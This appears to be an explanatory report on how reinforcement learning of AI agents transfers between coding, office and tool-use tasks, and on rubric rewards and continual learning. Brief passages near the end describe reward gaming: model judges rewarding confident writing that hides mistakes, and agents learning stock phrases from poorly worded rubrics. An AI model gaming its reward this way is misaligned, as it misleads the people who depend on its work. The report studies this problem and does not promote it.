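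The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they delegate. In a hypothetical case where agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, the overall rate would rise from about 30% to 52% if monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the work, even with no improvement in the agents.

Even so, these were real tasks, and agents completed many of them. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that success in training environments has at least some practical value.

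Agents' judgment seems to have improved less than their ability to carry out defined tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that for GPT-6.2 Astra, Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

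### Testing transfer directly

Researchers can separate transfer from practice by training a model on one set of tasks and comparing it with the original model on different ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. They used RL alone, with no further supervised fine-tuning. The reward was the share of hidden checks the agent's work passed. On tasks set in existing programs, the reward fell to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before.

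A second experiment included tests from kinds of work that were not in the training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing. None involved software engineering. Both teams work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and so has an interest in showing that they are useful.

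| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro (software issues, similar format) | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, new harness) | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Coding | SWE-Marathon (building complete systems, new harness) | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Office work | Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Office work | Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
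| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Office work | Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The coding agent improved on all six outside benchmarks the team tried, including the three in the table. SWE-Marathon's tasks can take an agent many hours, much longer than anything in training. The gain on that benchmark was only four tasks out of 20, but the results as a whole are very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement also persisted in a different harness, so the agent had not just learned the conventions of one piece of software.

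Transfer from office work to software was weaker. The office agent gained 17.5 points on new office tasks, 5.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2 (two or three tasks). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 records of a stronger agent's work. The team also ran the full training only once. Poor attempts earned some reward just for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the gain may come from the agent trying harder.

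### Habits and knowledge

To find out what the coding agent had learned, Mehta and colleagues compared its work with the original model's, concentrating on tasks that only the trained version had solved. One task listed 20 requirements, and the original model built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task, while the trained model passed all 137. Such near misses were common. On DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing programs, the original model's median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

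The trained model was also better at finding ways to check its work. One SWE-Marathon task required a program to decompress files in the Zstandard format, but the workspace had no Zstandard program to test it against. The agent first wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that its decompressor recovered the originals. No training task involved compression. The team concludes that the agent had learned how to finish work, and that the original model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

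The agent's behavior changed in similar ways after the office training. The share of SWE-Bench Pro runs in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112. On an office task, the original model had compiled a partial catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the work complete. The trained model compared two views of the source data before continuing. Checking work against independent evidence is useful for both spreadsheets and programs.

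These results suggest that transfer falls somewhere between wide and narrow. A habit of testing can improve many kinds of work, but an agent can't test its work unless it can recognize a correct result. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, gives some support to this view. It reports that transfer depends on how well pretraining covered a subject, and that areas with little coverage, such as abstract logic, benefited very little from RL in other areas. If this is right, an agent can learn a skill once in a training environment and use it in many kinds of work, but it still needs a broad base model.

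### Why some training transfers better

RL can also improve a model on the subject it trains on while making it slightly worse on others. In one experiment in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), researchers trained a model on mathematics and tested it every 100 steps. After the first 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.74 percentage points on mathematics and fallen by 0.31 points on other subjects. The gap then grew, and levelled off after the model had seen all the training problems once.

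Agent training may transfer better because many kinds of agent work share the same actions. Most agent jobs require planning, requesting a tool, reading the result and recovering from errors, whereas a mathematics problem may require only the planning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes RL on about 2,000 general tool-use tasks. The model gained 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and 9.8 on a simulated retail service. The team also checked four non-agent benchmarks for signs of damage, and those scores stayed level or rose modestly.

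How well skills carry over also depends on the design of the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unfamiliar environments if their training environments had a lot of information to read and required complex planning. To test the first factor, the researchers added small amounts of irrelevant text to what agents saw during training, which consistently made them more robust in other domains. With irrelevant text present, an agent can't rely on the answer always appearing in the same place, so it has to learn how to find it.

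Repeated training on the same tasks can make an agent worse. When Mehta and colleagues trained their office agent on the 363 tasks a second and third time, its performance stopped improving and then declined. They suspect overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than repetition.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

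RL seems to transfer better than supervised fine-tuning. In their coding paper, Mehta and colleagues cite two comparisons. Chu and colleagues found that models trained with RL could handle new versions of a task's rules and images, while fine-tuned models tended to memorize the versions they had seen. Huan and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems with each method, and the benefits of RL carried over better to other subjects. This is consistent with *Breaking Barriers*, because RL can transfer better than fine-tuning and still do slight harm in some areas.

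In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张 summarizes a conversation between Millidge, Patel and others. Millidge's explanation is that fine-tuning also trains a model to reproduce wording that has nothing to do with why an answer is right. RL provides little information, and all of it is about whether the attempt succeeded.

Millidge, however, estimates that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If he is right, some of the breadth that people attribute to RL may come from mid-training.

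### Rewards for work that no program can check

Developers would depend less on transfer if they could train agents directly on law, finance and other office work. Such work is hard to reward because no test suite can check whether a memo gives good advice. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) lists several substitutes, including rubrics and language models that act as judges.

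Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes how one company writes such rubrics. Each criterion states one condition, which is judged met or unmet. The results combine into a reward, and criteria can carry different weights. For example, if three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the reward is the share of points earned, a memo that meets the first and third scores 0.7. RL can then compare this score with those of the agent's other attempts in the usual way.

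The wording of each criterion is hard to get right. In one of the company's examples, an agent had to tell a board which parts of a forecast it could approve immediately and which parts needed a lawyer's clearance. Paper Instruments compared three versions of a criterion on six possible answers, three complete and three incomplete:

- A criterion that required a particular phrase and order accepted one complete answer but rejected the other two.
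- A criterion that asked only for "a useful forecast update" accepted all six.
- A criterion that named what the board could approve and what still needed clearance accepted exactly the three complete answers.

The company thinks careful wording matters more than a stronger judge. A model trained on the first version would learn to use a stock phrase, and one trained on the second would have no reason to mention the lawyers.

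Paper Instruments chose not to make tasks from records of real users' requests. Such tasks would be realistic, but users leave out too many details. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the ten with the highest revenue. A reward based on that user's preference would penalize an agent that sensibly ranked the companies by market value. Experts can write clearer tasks, but their time is expensive, so the company generated all its tasks with software.

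Ultramarine, which was built on the open model GLM-5.3 Flash, gained an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks of professional work while generating 6.5% fewer tokens. On its developer's own test, it outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19. The developer reported these results itself, and its test may resemble the tasks it used for training. The results suggest that developers can train models directly on work that can't be checked, but they are not evidence that the skills carry over to other fields.

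Model judges also create new ways to cheat. A code checker at least runs the program, while a model grading a memo may reward confident writing that hides a mistake. Headline figures may also overstate progress on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI measured the recent speedup mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

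### Learning on the job

People start a job with a general education and learn the details from colleagues and their own mistakes. Continual learning would let a model do something similar by updating its parameters as it works. The base model would then need less specialized knowledge, and developers would not have to predict every job and build an environment for it. Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn over months or years depends on this ability.

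Current agents mostly rely on notes and the text in their context windows. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

Some developers already update their models often. Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on internal benchmarks every five hours and releases it only if it has improved, according to Charlie O'Neill, the third researcher in Patel's September discussion. But all of Cursor's customers share one model, so this differs from an agent that learns how a particular company works.

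Frequent small updates for a single company or task can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. According to 张's summary, O'Neill said this happens after a few hundred small updates with supervised fine-tuning, and also with distillation on the model's own outputs. RL changes the parameters much less, so it preserves old abilities better but can add only a little new knowledge.

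It may be possible to teach skills with RL and facts with another method. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) tests a technique that saves the changes RL makes to a model's parameters and adds them to a model that has learned new facts in another way. The researchers used RL to teach a model to work with software tools related to films, then applied the saved changes to 20 other categories of tool. Success rates were higher than the baseline in all 20, rising from 0% to 16.7% for advertising tools and from 0% to 11.1% for text messaging. This is a clear sign of transfer, but the model was still far from reliable in those two categories.

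Even if such methods improve, developers may keep pretraining new models. Millidge said that developers train new base models because an existing one eventually stops improving with further training. The three researchers expect the time between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, and would consider continual learning solved only at that point.
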